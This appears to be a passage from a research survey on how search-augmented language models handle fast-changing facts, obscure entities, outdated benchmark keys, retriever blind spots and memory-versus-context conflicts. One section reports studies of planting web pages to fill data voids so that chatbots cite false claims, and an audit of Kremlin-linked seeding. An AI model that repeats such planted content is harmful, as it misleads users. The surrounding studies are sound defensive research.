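*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a small set of questions written to be difficult even with a search engine. Six researchers worked on it for eight months, and each question took more than an hour on average. They wanted searches to return conflicting or unhelpful pages, and they revised each question until several models repeatedly failed on it. The larger version, Seal-Hard, has 254 questions. The hardest 111 form Seal-0, on which the models used for selection scored zero.

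For changing facts, the question writers had to cite a regularly updated source. They also recorded the year the answer last changed and the date to check it again. This kept maintenance manageable, but they left out questions whose answers change too often.

*LiveNewsBench* excludes questions whose answers might change. Its software takes major events from Wikipedia's archive of current events and gathers reports from about 100 reputable news outlets, published from three days before each event to eleven days after. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires information from at least two articles. Its instructions rule out questions with answers that might change, as well as anything a model could have known before January 2025. One of the questions is which US agency struck a Venezuelan dock in September 2025.

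GPT-5.1 also answers each question again from the articles, and the question is kept only if the two answers agree. A person then checked questions until 200 had passed, rejecting about 15%. Zhang and colleagues estimate that each release costs 700 dollars and plan a new one every quarter. Their test set for late 2025 covers events in November and December, so it tests whether a system can find a recent fact, not whether the system can replace an old answer with a new one. The events are also prominent enough for several newspapers to cover them.

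### What scores without search reveal

If a test of changing facts really required current information, a model without search should do badly. Zhang and colleagues tried this with seven models from 2025. These are some of the results:

| Model without search | FreshQA, all | FreshQA, fast-changing | Seal-Hard, fast-changing | LiveNewsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3% | 46.8% | 31.2% | 20.5% |
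| GPT-5.2 | 72.2% | 47.4% | 28.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 42.9% | 20.3% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7% | 34.4% | 21.9% | 14.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's 74.3% covers all of FreshQA, including questions whose answers never change. On the fast-changing subset, which makes a fairer comparison, it scores 46.8%. That is still high for a model with no access to current information. The questions stay the same from year to year, and an answer that usually changes within a year may not have changed since the model's training cutoff. Zhang and colleagues add that many of the changes are slow and predictable.

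Even on *LiveNewsBench*, models got up to 21.5% of questions right without search. Zhang and colleagues read the correct replies and found that some were informed guesses. Several models named the CIA as the agency behind the strike on the dock, a natural guess given its history of covert operations. The gain over the score without search is therefore better evidence about search than the final score is.

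Small differences in procedure can change such a baseline a great deal. Pham and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1 without search correctly answered only 1.6% of the fast-changing questions in Seal-Hard, while Zhang and colleagues later reported 21.9%. The model presumably did not change between the two tests, but different prompts, different graders or revised answers could each explain part of the gap. Seal-Hard has only 64 such questions, so one answer moves the score by about 1.6 points.

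In Pham and colleagues' experiments, questions with fast-changing answers remained hard even with search. OpenAI's o3 model with search correctly answered 39.2% of questions whose answers never change, 36.9% of those whose answers change slowly and 17.2% of those whose answers change fast. It was right 45.9% of the time when the answer had last changed before 2024, but 14.5% of the time when it had changed in 2025.

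Search even lowered some scores. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on never-changing questions when it received search results, and rose only from 6.2% to 7.8% on fast-changing ones. The drop resembles the harm that Mallen and colleagues saw with popular subjects, although here the writers had chosen questions that bring up misleading pages. GPT-5 did much better with search, which raised its score on all of Seal-Hard from 37.8% to 63.8%. But Pham and colleagues tested it after publishing their questions, and they warn that a model with search might have found the answers in the published data.

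On *LiveNewsBench*, search helped every model that Zhang and colleagues tested both with and without it. Models could make up to five queries and five page visits per question. DeepSeek V3.2 with thinking rose from 10.0% to 84.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.0% to 82.0% and Gemini 3 Pro from 20.5% to 60.5%.

The software around a model affected scores as much as the model itself did. GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% with the researchers' search tool and 90.0% with OpenAI's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 82.0% with the researchers' tool to 40.0% with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues couldn't inspect either company's tool, so they could only guess at the reasons. Some failures had nothing to do with finding or judging evidence. For example, Kimi K2 Thinking failed to request a search or a page in the correct format on 44% of the questions.

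A score of 90% shows that a good system from late 2025 could usually find a recent, well-reported fact with a fixed answer, which is easier than naming Kelderby Town's coach.

### Answer keys that go out of date

A test can also become unreliable when facts change and nobody updates its answer key. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the world's most populous country. The answer key to one widely used test set, published in 2023, still lists China, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

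The study examined five older question sets. It picked out the time-sensitive questions in each and used software to look up the current answers, mostly on Wikipedia. It then calculated three measures, each as a share of the time-sensitive questions.

- The *dataset drift score* is the share for which the key disagrees with the current answer.
- The *evaluation misleading rate* is the share for which a model gives the current answer but the key marks it wrong.
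- The *temporal alignment gap* is the share for which the model matches the current answer minus the share for which it matches the key.

Suppose a test has 100 time-sensitive questions and its answer key is out of date for 30 of them. The drift score is 30%. If a model gives the current answer to 12 of those 30, its misleading rate is 12%. If it matches the current answer on 50 questions overall and the key on 45, the gap is 5 points, so the test understates the model's accuracy.

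As of July 2025, drift scores ranged from 24% for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, to 64% for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019. The highest misleading rate was 24%, for GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. Across all combinations of model and question set, 70% of the gaps were positive.

The drift scores are probably too high. When people checked a sample of the looked-up answers, only about 90% accurately reflected the evidence the software had found, and a wrong lookup is likely to count as drift even when the fact hasn't changed. The figure for BoolQ is especially hard to accept, because random guesses would match a yes-or-no answer key about half the time. The scores also cover only the time-sensitive questions in each set. If those made up a tenth of a set, a drift score of 30% would mean that 3% of the set's answers were out of date.

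An outdated answer key adds noise to the scores and also penalises systems for using search results. If the key still names Martin Oakes, a system that finds Lindqvist's appointment loses a mark that it would have gained by ignoring the search results. Outdated supporting text causes a similar problem. BoolQ comes with a passage for each question, and when Jiang and colleagues included these passages, the gap for one small Qwen model moved from +2.7 points to −12.2 because the passages shifted the model towards the outdated answers.

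### CRAG, which labels both popularity and speed of change

Most of these tests vary either how popular the subject is or how quickly the facts change. Yang and colleagues compared CRAG with five earlier question sets, and only CRAG explicitly covered both changing facts and less popular subjects.

Its 4,409 questions come from two sources. Annotators wrote 2,425 questions that people might ask and found the answers on the web. The other 1,984 come from more than 600 templates filled with entities from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. Only the template questions have popularity labels. They are split almost equally among questions about popular ("head"), middling ("torso") and obscure ("tail") entities, with a separate rule of thumb for judging the popularity of each type of entity.

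Yang and colleagues label each question by how quickly its answer changes: 437 are real-time, 564 fast-changing, 1,007 slow-changing and 2,401 static. To keep the answer key valid, they saved up to 50 web pages for each question, along with a copy of the database, at the time they asked it. They tell the model that time and count an answer as correct if it was correct then. This makes the test repeatable, but it doesn't test what happens when pages age between being saved and the question being asked, as they might in a real search system.

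A fully correct answer scores 1, an acceptable one 0.5, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The average of these scores is called "truthfulness". Automatic grading counts fully correct and acceptable answers alike as right, so truthfulness becomes the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

By this measure, simple retrieval made GPT-4 Turbo perform worse in 2024. Without documents, it got 33.5% of questions right and 13.5% wrong. With web pages and database results, it got 43.6% right and 30.1% wrong, so its truthfulness fell from 20% to about 13%. It declined to answer far less often, but more of the extra answers were wrong than right.

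The breakdown by popularity is more encouraging for retrieval, which helped with less popular entities but hurt with popular ones, as it did on PopQA. Without documents, GPT-4 Turbo's truthfulness was 21% for popular entities, 11% for moderately popular ones and 8% for obscure ones. Retrieval lowered the score for popular entities by 4 points, to roughly 17%, and raised the other two by 7 and 6 points, to roughly 18% and 14%.

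Truthfulness was much lower for real-time and fast-changing questions. The same was true of five commercial systems that Yang and colleagues tested between May and July 2024, including ChatGPT Plus and Copilot Pro. These systems did better overall, but between 16% and 25% of their answers were wrong.

However, how fast an answer changes is related to the question's subject. Of the 437 real-time questions, 434 are about finance, and most of the fast-changing questions are about finance or sport. More than half of the static questions are about films or general knowledge. A question about a share price may be hard because the price keeps changing, or because the system has to find the right number in a table.

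The popularity labels don't have this problem to the same degree, because questions about popular and obscure entities use the same templates. *CacheRAG* (Sun and Chen, 2026) lists the question types in a subset of 578 template questions. About 45% of the questions about popular entities have changing answers, compared with 48% for moderately popular entities and 50% for obscure ones. These differences are too small to explain much of the gap between popular and obscure entities.

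Sun and Chen also tested newer systems on the same questions. Their own system, CacheRAG, turns each question into a database query, using stored examples of successful queries, and searches more widely if the first attempt finds too little. These are the results for the DeepSeek-V3 model from memory and for CacheRAG, which uses the same model:

| | Popular | Middling | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
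| **DeepSeek-V3 from memory** | | | |
| Right | 48.7% | 39.4% | 31.9% |
| Wrong | 13.4% | 15.8% | 12.8% |
| No answer | 38.0% | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| **CacheRAG** | | | |
| Right | 84.0% | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Wrong | 12.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| No answer | 3.7% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

When answering from memory, DeepSeek-V3 was no more likely to be wrong about obscure entities than about popular ones, but it declined to answer more often. Database search reduced the accuracy gap between popular and obscure entities from about 17 points to 4, which suggests that obscurity matters much less when a source reliably contains the fact. But the questions came from the same databases that CacheRAG searches, and an obscure club is unlikely to have such a tidy entry. Yang and colleagues estimated that even 50 saved web pages contained the answer to only 74% of the template questions, compared with 93% of the questions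 that annotators wrote from the web.

Neither paper reports accuracy for each combination of entity popularity and how fast the answer changes. Sun and Chen count the questions in each combination, such as the 39 about obscure entities with fast-changing answers, but report accuracy only by popularity. Their results therefore can't show whether a changing answer lowers accuracy more for an obscure entity than for a popular one.

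The subset is also too small to reveal any but a very large effect. It contains 94 changing and 94 static questions about obscure entities, and 85 changing and 102 static questions about popular ones. If accuracy is near 50%, the drop caused by change would have to be about 20 points larger for obscure entities than for popular ones for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With all 1,984 template questions and a similar mix, a difference of about 11 points would be enough.

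## Why search misses pages about obscure things

Search should supply facts about obscure subjects that a model doesn't remember well, but the pages containing those facts are also harder to find. Suppose someone asks who designed Kelderby Town's main stand. A page that names the architect may exist but rank below the few that reach the model. The search may instead return a page about a club with a similar name. Or the page may not exist, or may be missing from the search engine's index, its stored record of the web. The wrong answer could look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ, since improving the retriever won't help if the page doesn't exist.

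Most of the evidence here concerns obscurity, but search can also temporarily miss a page because it is new. If Kelderby announced Lindqvist's appointment this morning, for example, search engines might not have indexed the announcement yet.

### How a vector retriever ranks a rare name

A vector retriever does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Its neural network, the encoder, computes an embedding, or vector, for every passage in advance, and the system stores the results. When a question arrives, the same encoder, or a second one trained alongside it, does the same for the question. The cosine that ranks the passages compares the question's vector **q** with each passage's vector **d**:

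cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

In a simplified example, each vector has three numbers. The first two describe the topic and the third identifies the club. The question about the stand is (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). A history of Kelderby Town that names the architect in passing is (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), and an article about the design of another club's stand is (0.8, 0.6, −0.1). The history has a similarity of 0.95 to the question and the article 0.98, so the wrong page ranks first. If the encoder made the third number ten times as large in each vector, the similarities would be 0.97 and 0, and the history would rank first. The individual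 numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings, but a name can similarly have too little effect on the similarity score.

Training determines that weight. The encoder learns from questions paired with passages that answer them. Each training step makes the vectors of a matching pair more similar and moves the question's vector away from those of other passages. As a result, the vectors of names that come up often end up far apart. "Kelderby" probably never comes up, so training doesn't separate it from the names of other small football clubs. Word matching avoids this problem because it gives rare words more weight.

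Vector retrievers had already overtaken word matching on popular question sets when Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, exposed this weakness. They turned 24 kinds of Wikidata fact into questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" and called the set EntityQuestions. They compared DPR, a leading vector retriever of the time, with BM25, the standard word-matching formula. These are the shares of questions for which the top 20 Wikipedia passages included one with the answer:

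| Questions | DPR (vectors) | BM25 (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, the set DPR was trained on | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, average | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| Where was [person] born? | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| Who is [person] married to? | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| What is the capital of [place]? | 77.3% | 90.6% |

Sciavolino and colleagues sorted entities by the number of Wikipedia links to them. DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity.

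Rarity was only part of the problem. After further training on up to 8,000 birthplace questions, DPR reached 73.9% on birthplace questions about entirely different people, almost level with BM25. The encoder could distinguish unfamiliar names once it had learned that birthplace questions depend on them. Retraining only the passage encoder achieved nearly as much (72.8%), whereas retraining only the question encoder reached 45.4%. Before the extra training, the vectors for passages that answered birthplace questions were so close together that even a good question vector could hardly single one out. The extra training also lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%, and it raised the average on EntityQuestions only to 56.2%.

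### Predicting which entities search will miss

Passage vectors are computed before anyone asks a question, so an operator might be able to spot hard-to-find entities in advance. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *With Argus Eyes*, using a measure called the Retrieval Probability Score (RPS).

They sampled seven million Wikidata entities at random, kept those with an English Wikipedia page, and used the first paragraph of the page to compute each entity's vector. Their queries are other entities that Wikidata links directly to the target. For a particular St Martin's Church, one such query is Romanesque architecture, again represented by its first Wikipedia paragraph. The target then competes with 799 randomly chosen entities that have no direct link to the query, which makes a pool of 800. If *T* is the set of queries for an entity *x*, then

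RPS*ₖ*(*x*) = (1/|*T*|) × Σ hit*ₖ*(*x*, *t*), summed over every query *t* in *T*

where hit*ₖ* is 1 if *x* ranks among the *k* candidates most similar to the query, and 0 otherwise. If the church has four linked entities and reaches the top 50 for only one of them, its RPS with a budget of 50 is 0.25.

Contriever, a widely used vector retriever, included the target in its top 50 of 800 candidates only about 11% of the time on average, even though the competing entities had no direct connection to the query. Picking 50 candidates at random would include it 6% of the time. ReasonIR, a newer retriever trained for harder searches, did much better, but it also rarely found some entities.

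To predict these blind spots, Taghavi and colleagues trained a small model for each of eight retrievers to estimate an entity's RPS from its vector alone. The estimates correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78, so an operator could flag likely failures before indexing a collection or running a search.

Their remedy, ARGUS, adds reference text to the documents. Software finds the names in each document, predicts their RPS and flags any below 0.3. It then uses word matching to look up each flagged name in a collection of Wikipedia first paragraphs and takes the best two matches. One version adds a copy of the document for each matched paragraph, with that paragraph attached. The other uses a language model to write a single extra copy with short explanations after the names. Both versions keep the original document in the index.

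The usual score for ranked results is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each relevant document earns credit, which is divided by log₂(*i* + 1), where *i* is its position in the ranking. nDCG is the sum of these discounted credits divided by the highest sum any ordering could achieve. With a single relevant document, nDCG@5 is 100 if it comes first, 63 if it comes second, 50 if it comes third and 0 if it falls outside the top five.

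Attaching whole paragraphs raised nDCG@5 by an average of 3.4 points and nDCG@10 by 4.5 across eight retrievers and three test sets. The original nDCG@5 averages ranged from about 5 to 29, so the gain is worthwhile, but most of the problem remains. The copies produced by a language model helped about half as much. Adding unrelated paragraphs did little, which suggests that the text's content matters, not just its quantity. It is less clear how much the RPS predictions contribute. For one retriever on one test set, explaining only the flagged names beat explaining every name by 0.6 or 1.3 points, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses.

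An average of 0.11 also doesn't mean that nine out of ten real searches fail. Someone looking for a church is far more likely to type its name than to submit a paragraph on Romanesque architecture, and the name gives the retriever much more useful information.

Low retrievability also differs from low popularity. The RPS formula doesn't measure fame, so a famous entity could score worse than an obscure one with a distinctive description. Taghavi and colleagues take their results as a sign that retrievers have their own long-tail problem, but EntityQuestions is better evidence for that because it directly compares common entities with rare ones. ARGUS can only add text that somebody has written. If Wikipedia has no article on Kelderby Town, the lookup finds nothing useful and may attach a paragraph about a different club.

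### Names that differ by a small part

Search sometimes ranks a page about a near namesake above the right page. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about the birthplace of John XIX, an eleventh-century pope. The answer is Rome, but Contriever's top result was about John X of Antioch, a patriarch born in Latakia, Syria. Such names are rare in a retriever's training data, so the vectors mostly reflect the common word "John" and hardly reflect the numeral that distinguishes the two men.

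The study divides the PopQA questions by how often their subjects occur. Long-tail subjects have frequencies between 10 and 100, infrequent ones between 100 and 10,000, and frequent ones above that. A search succeeds if the answer appears in the top ten passages:

| Retriever | Long-tail | Infrequent | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (words) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (vectors) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
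| NV-Embed (vectors) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (vectors) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

BM25 beats the untreated vector retrievers only on long-tail subjects. It does badly on famous ones, probably because their names occur in so many passages that matching the name isn't enough to find the right one. NV-Embed is larger and more recent than Contriever. It scores about ten points higher than Contriever on the other two groups but less than three points higher on the long tail, so larger encoders haven't solved the problem by themselves.

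RPDR is a version of Contriever with extra training on about 22,000 generated questions, chosen from a larger set about little-viewed entities. To choose them, Zhang and colleagues convert each question into a vector and have another model reconstruct the text from the vector alone. If the reconstructed text still contains the name, such as "John XIX", the vector has preserved it and the question is useful for training. Otherwise, they discard the question.

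Training Contriever on randomly selected long-tail questions raised its long-tail score from 52.3% to 66.8%, while training it on the same number of questions selected by the reconstruction test raised the score to 74.5%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from training on rare names, and the rest came from how the questions were selected. Better retrieval also improved answers. GPT-3.5 answered 22.7% of the long-tail questions correctly without retrieved passages, 29.7% with passages from Contriever and 41.4% with passages from RPDR.

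The extra training questions came from templates much like PopQA's own, so the gain would probably be smaller for questions that people phrase in their own words. But familiar phrasing can't fully explain the gain, because training on entities of all popularities did little to improve long-tail answers.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 of RPDR's remaining misses and found that 72% involved names with complex structures or rare characters, such as Ernő Noskó, a footballer. The reconstruction test had excluded names like these from training. Word matching suits them better, and a classifier that sends each question to either BM25 or RPDR raised the long-tail score to 79.1%. Another 24% came from ambiguous questions. For instance, "Finale" is the title of both an album and a song, but the answer key accepts only one of their creators.

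A system can also identify the entity in the question and fetch documents about it directly, instead of comparing the whole question with every passage. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024), in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, found that this gave more accurate answers than either word matching or vectors. This method still depends on identifying the right entity, which even recent language models often fail to do. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests models on questions that require identifying an entity, looking up its properties and doing a calculation. Identifying the wrong entity accounted for 14% of the failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and 40% of those of Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model. But the questions require several steps and their subjects aren't necessarily obscure, so these figures are weak evidence about rare names.

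### When no page exists

Few studies separate pages that don't exist from pages that the search missed. In *Salient Knowledge Pathways*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) did so for a system that answers questions about images, such as when the monument in a photograph was built. They sorted 1,200 failures on the ViQuAE dataset by cause. In 26.0% of them, the entity was absent from the collection the system searched. In another 12.1%, the collection covered the entity but the search missed it. The rest had other causes, such as questions that need several steps or text in the image that the system misread.

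On these figures, missing coverage causes about twice as many failures as poor retrieval. The ratio may not hold for ordinary text questions, because this system has to recognise what is in the image before it searches, and it searches a fixed collection rather than the whole web. The paper also acknowledges that some of its other figures are inconsistent, so the percentages are best treated as approximate.

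Mohammad and Bayazıt's system was 74.3% accurate for entities with more than 10,000 monthly page views, but only 41.2% accurate for those with fewer than 100. They attribute the drop to the collection rather than their system's design because a rival system showed a similar drop, from 71.1% to 40.3%. This doesn't fully support their conclusion, since both systems could be equally bad at finding rare entities. A test with wider coverage provides more convincing evidence. Adding about 140 million passages and live lookups in Google's database of entities raised accuracy from 44.9% to 52.7% on the less popular half of the entities, but only from 70.1% to 71.4% on the more popular half.

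A search rarely returns nothing, even when little has been written about the subject. In one failure, a system was asked about an image of a regional monument that Wikipedia mentions only twice. The search returned text about better-documented landmarks nearby, and the system gave the year as 1923 instead of 1956. Coverage can also be thin across a whole language, which may contribute to chatbots' lower accuracy on Hindi news.

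### When one page decides the answer

Even when a search finds a page about an obscure subject, that page may be the only one. If a fan site names the wrong architect for Kelderby Town's stand, nothing else in the results contradicts it. A similar mistake about Real Madrid's stadium would appear among dozens of pages that give the right name. With a single page, there is no inter-context conflict to indicate that the source may be wrong.

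*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, calls searches with few results from legitimate sources "data voids". Obscurity is one cause, but change can also be a cause. In the hours after Kelderby dismissed Oakes, the only page about Oakes's successor might have been a supporter's rumour.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a single page can fill such a gap. They made up 56 topics, most of them harmless or absurd, and published one page about each. One page falsely claimed that small aircraft are always red. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones.

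The planted page appeared in 31% of these tests, nearly always as a cited source for something in the answer. The rate was 42.3% for the 41 topics whose pages the researchers had placed on an established, indexed site or submitted for indexing. These are 73% of the topics, and 73% of 42.3% is 31%, so the other 15 pages can hardly have appeared at all. A page that no search engine has indexed doesn't affect the answers, whether or not it is accurate.

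Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. Sceptical questions made the page slightly less likely to appear and a warning slightly more likely, but Guerra and colleagues found no evidence that the question's tone or the choice of chatbot had a large effect. They also tied one invented claim to a heavily reported news story, and the page containing it appeared in only 11.1% of tests. This single case is consistent with the idea that a planted page is less likely to appear when a topic has plenty of other coverage.

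The 42.3% figure is probably close to a worst case for indexed pages, because the questions contained the planted pages' key terms and no reliable page about the invented claims existed. It also includes responses that cited a planted page while warning against it, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot endorsed the false claim.

Tests with real disinformation give lower figures. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, relied on obscure prompts, and didn't distinguish answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They ran 13 prompts repeatedly on ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini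 and Grok from two countries. Of the 416 responses, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

Almost all of the 34 responses that cited Pravda came from ten narrow prompts about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. With 32 responses per prompt, about one in ten responses to these prompts cited Pravda, compared with almost none of the 96 responses to three prompts about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with false stories so that chatbots will repeat them. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, puts more weight on deliberate seeding.

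The two explanations are partly compatible, because a planted story has most influence where nobody else has covered the subject. They can't be fully separated using the audit. Several of the narrow prompts closely followed the wording of Pravda stories, so ordinary word matching would have favoured those pages whatever their publishers intended. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, and only four of the 21 responses that supported a false claim cited a Pravda page as evidence. In the other 17, the claim must have come from other pages, the model's memory or the prompt itself.

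## When outdated memory wins over a current page

A chatbot can give an outdated answer even when search returns the right page. If the club's announcement names Anna Lindqvist but the model's training text mentioned Martin Oakes hundreds of times, the reply may still be "Martin Oakes". This failure mainly affects facts that change, since the memory of a stable fact doesn't go out of date. Obscurity seems to make it less likely, because models more readily use the retrieved answer over a memorised one when the subject is little known.

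### Types of conflict and how researchers test them

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) lists three types of conflict: context-memory conflict (a document against the weights), inter-context conflict (one document against another) and *intra-memory conflict* (a disagreement within the weights). As an example of the third type, if the training text covered both Oakes and the previous coach, the model may name either, depending on the question's wording.

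All three can affect a single answer, but most experiments study context-memory conflict. *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers ask a question *q* without documents and record the model's answer, M(*q*). They then write a passage *c* that contradicts this answer and ask again with the passage included. The new answer, M(*c*, *q*), may match the memorised answer, the passage or neither.

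A common summary is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = *m* / (*m* + *p*)

Here *m* is the number of memorised answers and *p* is the number that match the passage. If a model gives 20 memorised answers, 60 from the passage and 20 that match neither, its ratio is 25%. It would also be 25% with 5 memorised answers, 15 from the passage and 80 that match neither, because the ratio leaves out that last group.

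The passages in these tests are usually false, because researchers have to invent something that contradicts the model's correct memory. A model that keeps its memorised answer is therefore often right in the experiment, but it would be wrong if the passage reported a real change.

### Two early results that seemed opposed

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan, not Germany, in 1917. They gave the altered passages to T5 models they had fine-tuned (trained further) to answer questions from a retrieved passage, and counted only questions the model had answered correctly from the original text.

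The models often ignored the change. A model fine-tuned on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time. A model fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, returned to the original answer up to 75% of the time. Larger models also relied more on memory. On questions that came from the fine-tuning data or shared answers with it, the memorisation ratio rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

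Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got nearly the opposite result with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and six other models. They asked each model for an answer and a supporting paragraph. To remove less stable answers, they kept a question only if the model gave the same answer again after reading its own paragraph. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When the models saw only these passages, most of them abandoned their memorised answers almost every time.

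Adding a passage that agreed with the model's memory changed the outcome. These are the memorisation ratios on PopQA:

| Passages for and against the memorised answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for, two against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| One for, two against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| One for, one against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Two for, two against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
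| Two for, one against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

GPT-4 kept its memorised answer half the time even when two of the three passages contradicted it. When one passage supported the answer and one contradicted it, GPT-4 kept its answer about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4 but strongly affected some other models. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

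This is a problem for facts that change, because a search about Kelderby's coach is likely to return old pages that agree with the model's outdated memory alongside the one page that corrects it. Even that page may mention the old answer, since an announcement of Lindqvist's appointment would probably say that she succeeds Oakes. Sun and colleagues describe earlier work, using realistic documents, in which models were more likely to keep a mistaken answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

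Xie and colleagues' results may slightly exaggerate the preference for memory. The passage that agreed with the model's memory was the model's own earlier writing, so familiar wording could have contributed. PopQA's facts also hardly change, so the experiment measures the effect of popularity but not the effect of change.

### The "three regimes" explanation

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that the two results are compatible because different factors matter in different situations. The document's quality matters most when a model sees only one document, while the strength of the model's memory matters most when its own answer competes openly with the document. If the instructions specify which source to use, they outweigh everything else.

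The paper tests this with 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by the popularity of their subjects. In one condition, the model saw a false sentence followed by the question. In another, it answered from memory first, and the next message told it that a new source disagreed and supplied the same sentence. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer:

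| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, popular | After answering, obscure | After answering, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

Four of the five models kept their earlier answers much more often when the subject was popular. DeepSeek's low figures partly reflect hedging, since about a quarter of its replies after answering matched neither source. The difference between popular and obscure subjects probably comes partly from missing knowledge. The models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly from memory, so many of the answers they abandoned on obscure subjects may have been guesses.

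A search-based chatbot usually reads its results before it answers, which is closer to the "sentence alone" condition. A follow-up question is closer to the other condition, in which models are most likely to keep their answer from memory. For example, someone might ask about Kelderby's coach, get "Martin Oakes" from memory and then ask the chatbot to check.

Jeripity Venkata's explanation of the two early results is only partly convincing. It attributes the difference between them to coherence. Swapping a name leaves a passage whose other details still fit the original answer, while a freshly written passage has no such clues. But the paper never varies coherence itself, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges. Xie and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of passage, and found that the same models kept their remembered answers when given passages with swapped names but adopted the answers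 in fluent ones.

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, provide further support from 31 models. They contradicted facts such as a country's capital, either in one sentence or in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The passage made the contradicting answer more likely in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. But length alone sometimes had a similar effect. In one Pythia model, adding a paragraph about plant cells after the false sentence raised the share of answers that agreed with that sentence from 29% to 93%. In several newer models, unrelated text had the opposite effect.

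Coherence also can't be the whole explanation, because Longpre and colleagues' models had a different kind of memory, formed by fine-tuning on particular questions and answers. The memorisation ratio was 27.1% when a test question's answer had also appeared in the fine-tuning data, and 1.5% when it hadn't. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also attributes this effect almost entirely to fine-tuning, and reports that models rarely gave memorised answers when they received many retrieved passages. Jeripity Venkata summarises Longpre and colleagues' result as a 47% reliance on memory, but the rates varied too much between datasets for a single figure to represent them well.

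Training can also teach a model to ignore documents. Longpre and colleagues found that models relied more on memory if the passages they saw during fine-tuning were often irrelevant. Adding passages with swapped names to the fine-tuning data cut the memorization ratio, which measures how often a model gives the remembered answer instead of the one in the passage, from 27.1% to 1.9%. It also raised accuracy by about seven points on unaltered test questions whose answers hadn't appeared in fine-tuning. The 2021 models' reliance on memory therefore came at least partly from how researchers trained them.

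### What instructions and wording can do

If instructions outweigh everything else, a developer could tell the model to trust the search results. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 100 questions, giving them a document with a false answer. When told to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 adopted it 6% of the time, Claude 8% and Gemini 12%, but Llama still adopted it 51% of the time and DeepSeek 71%.

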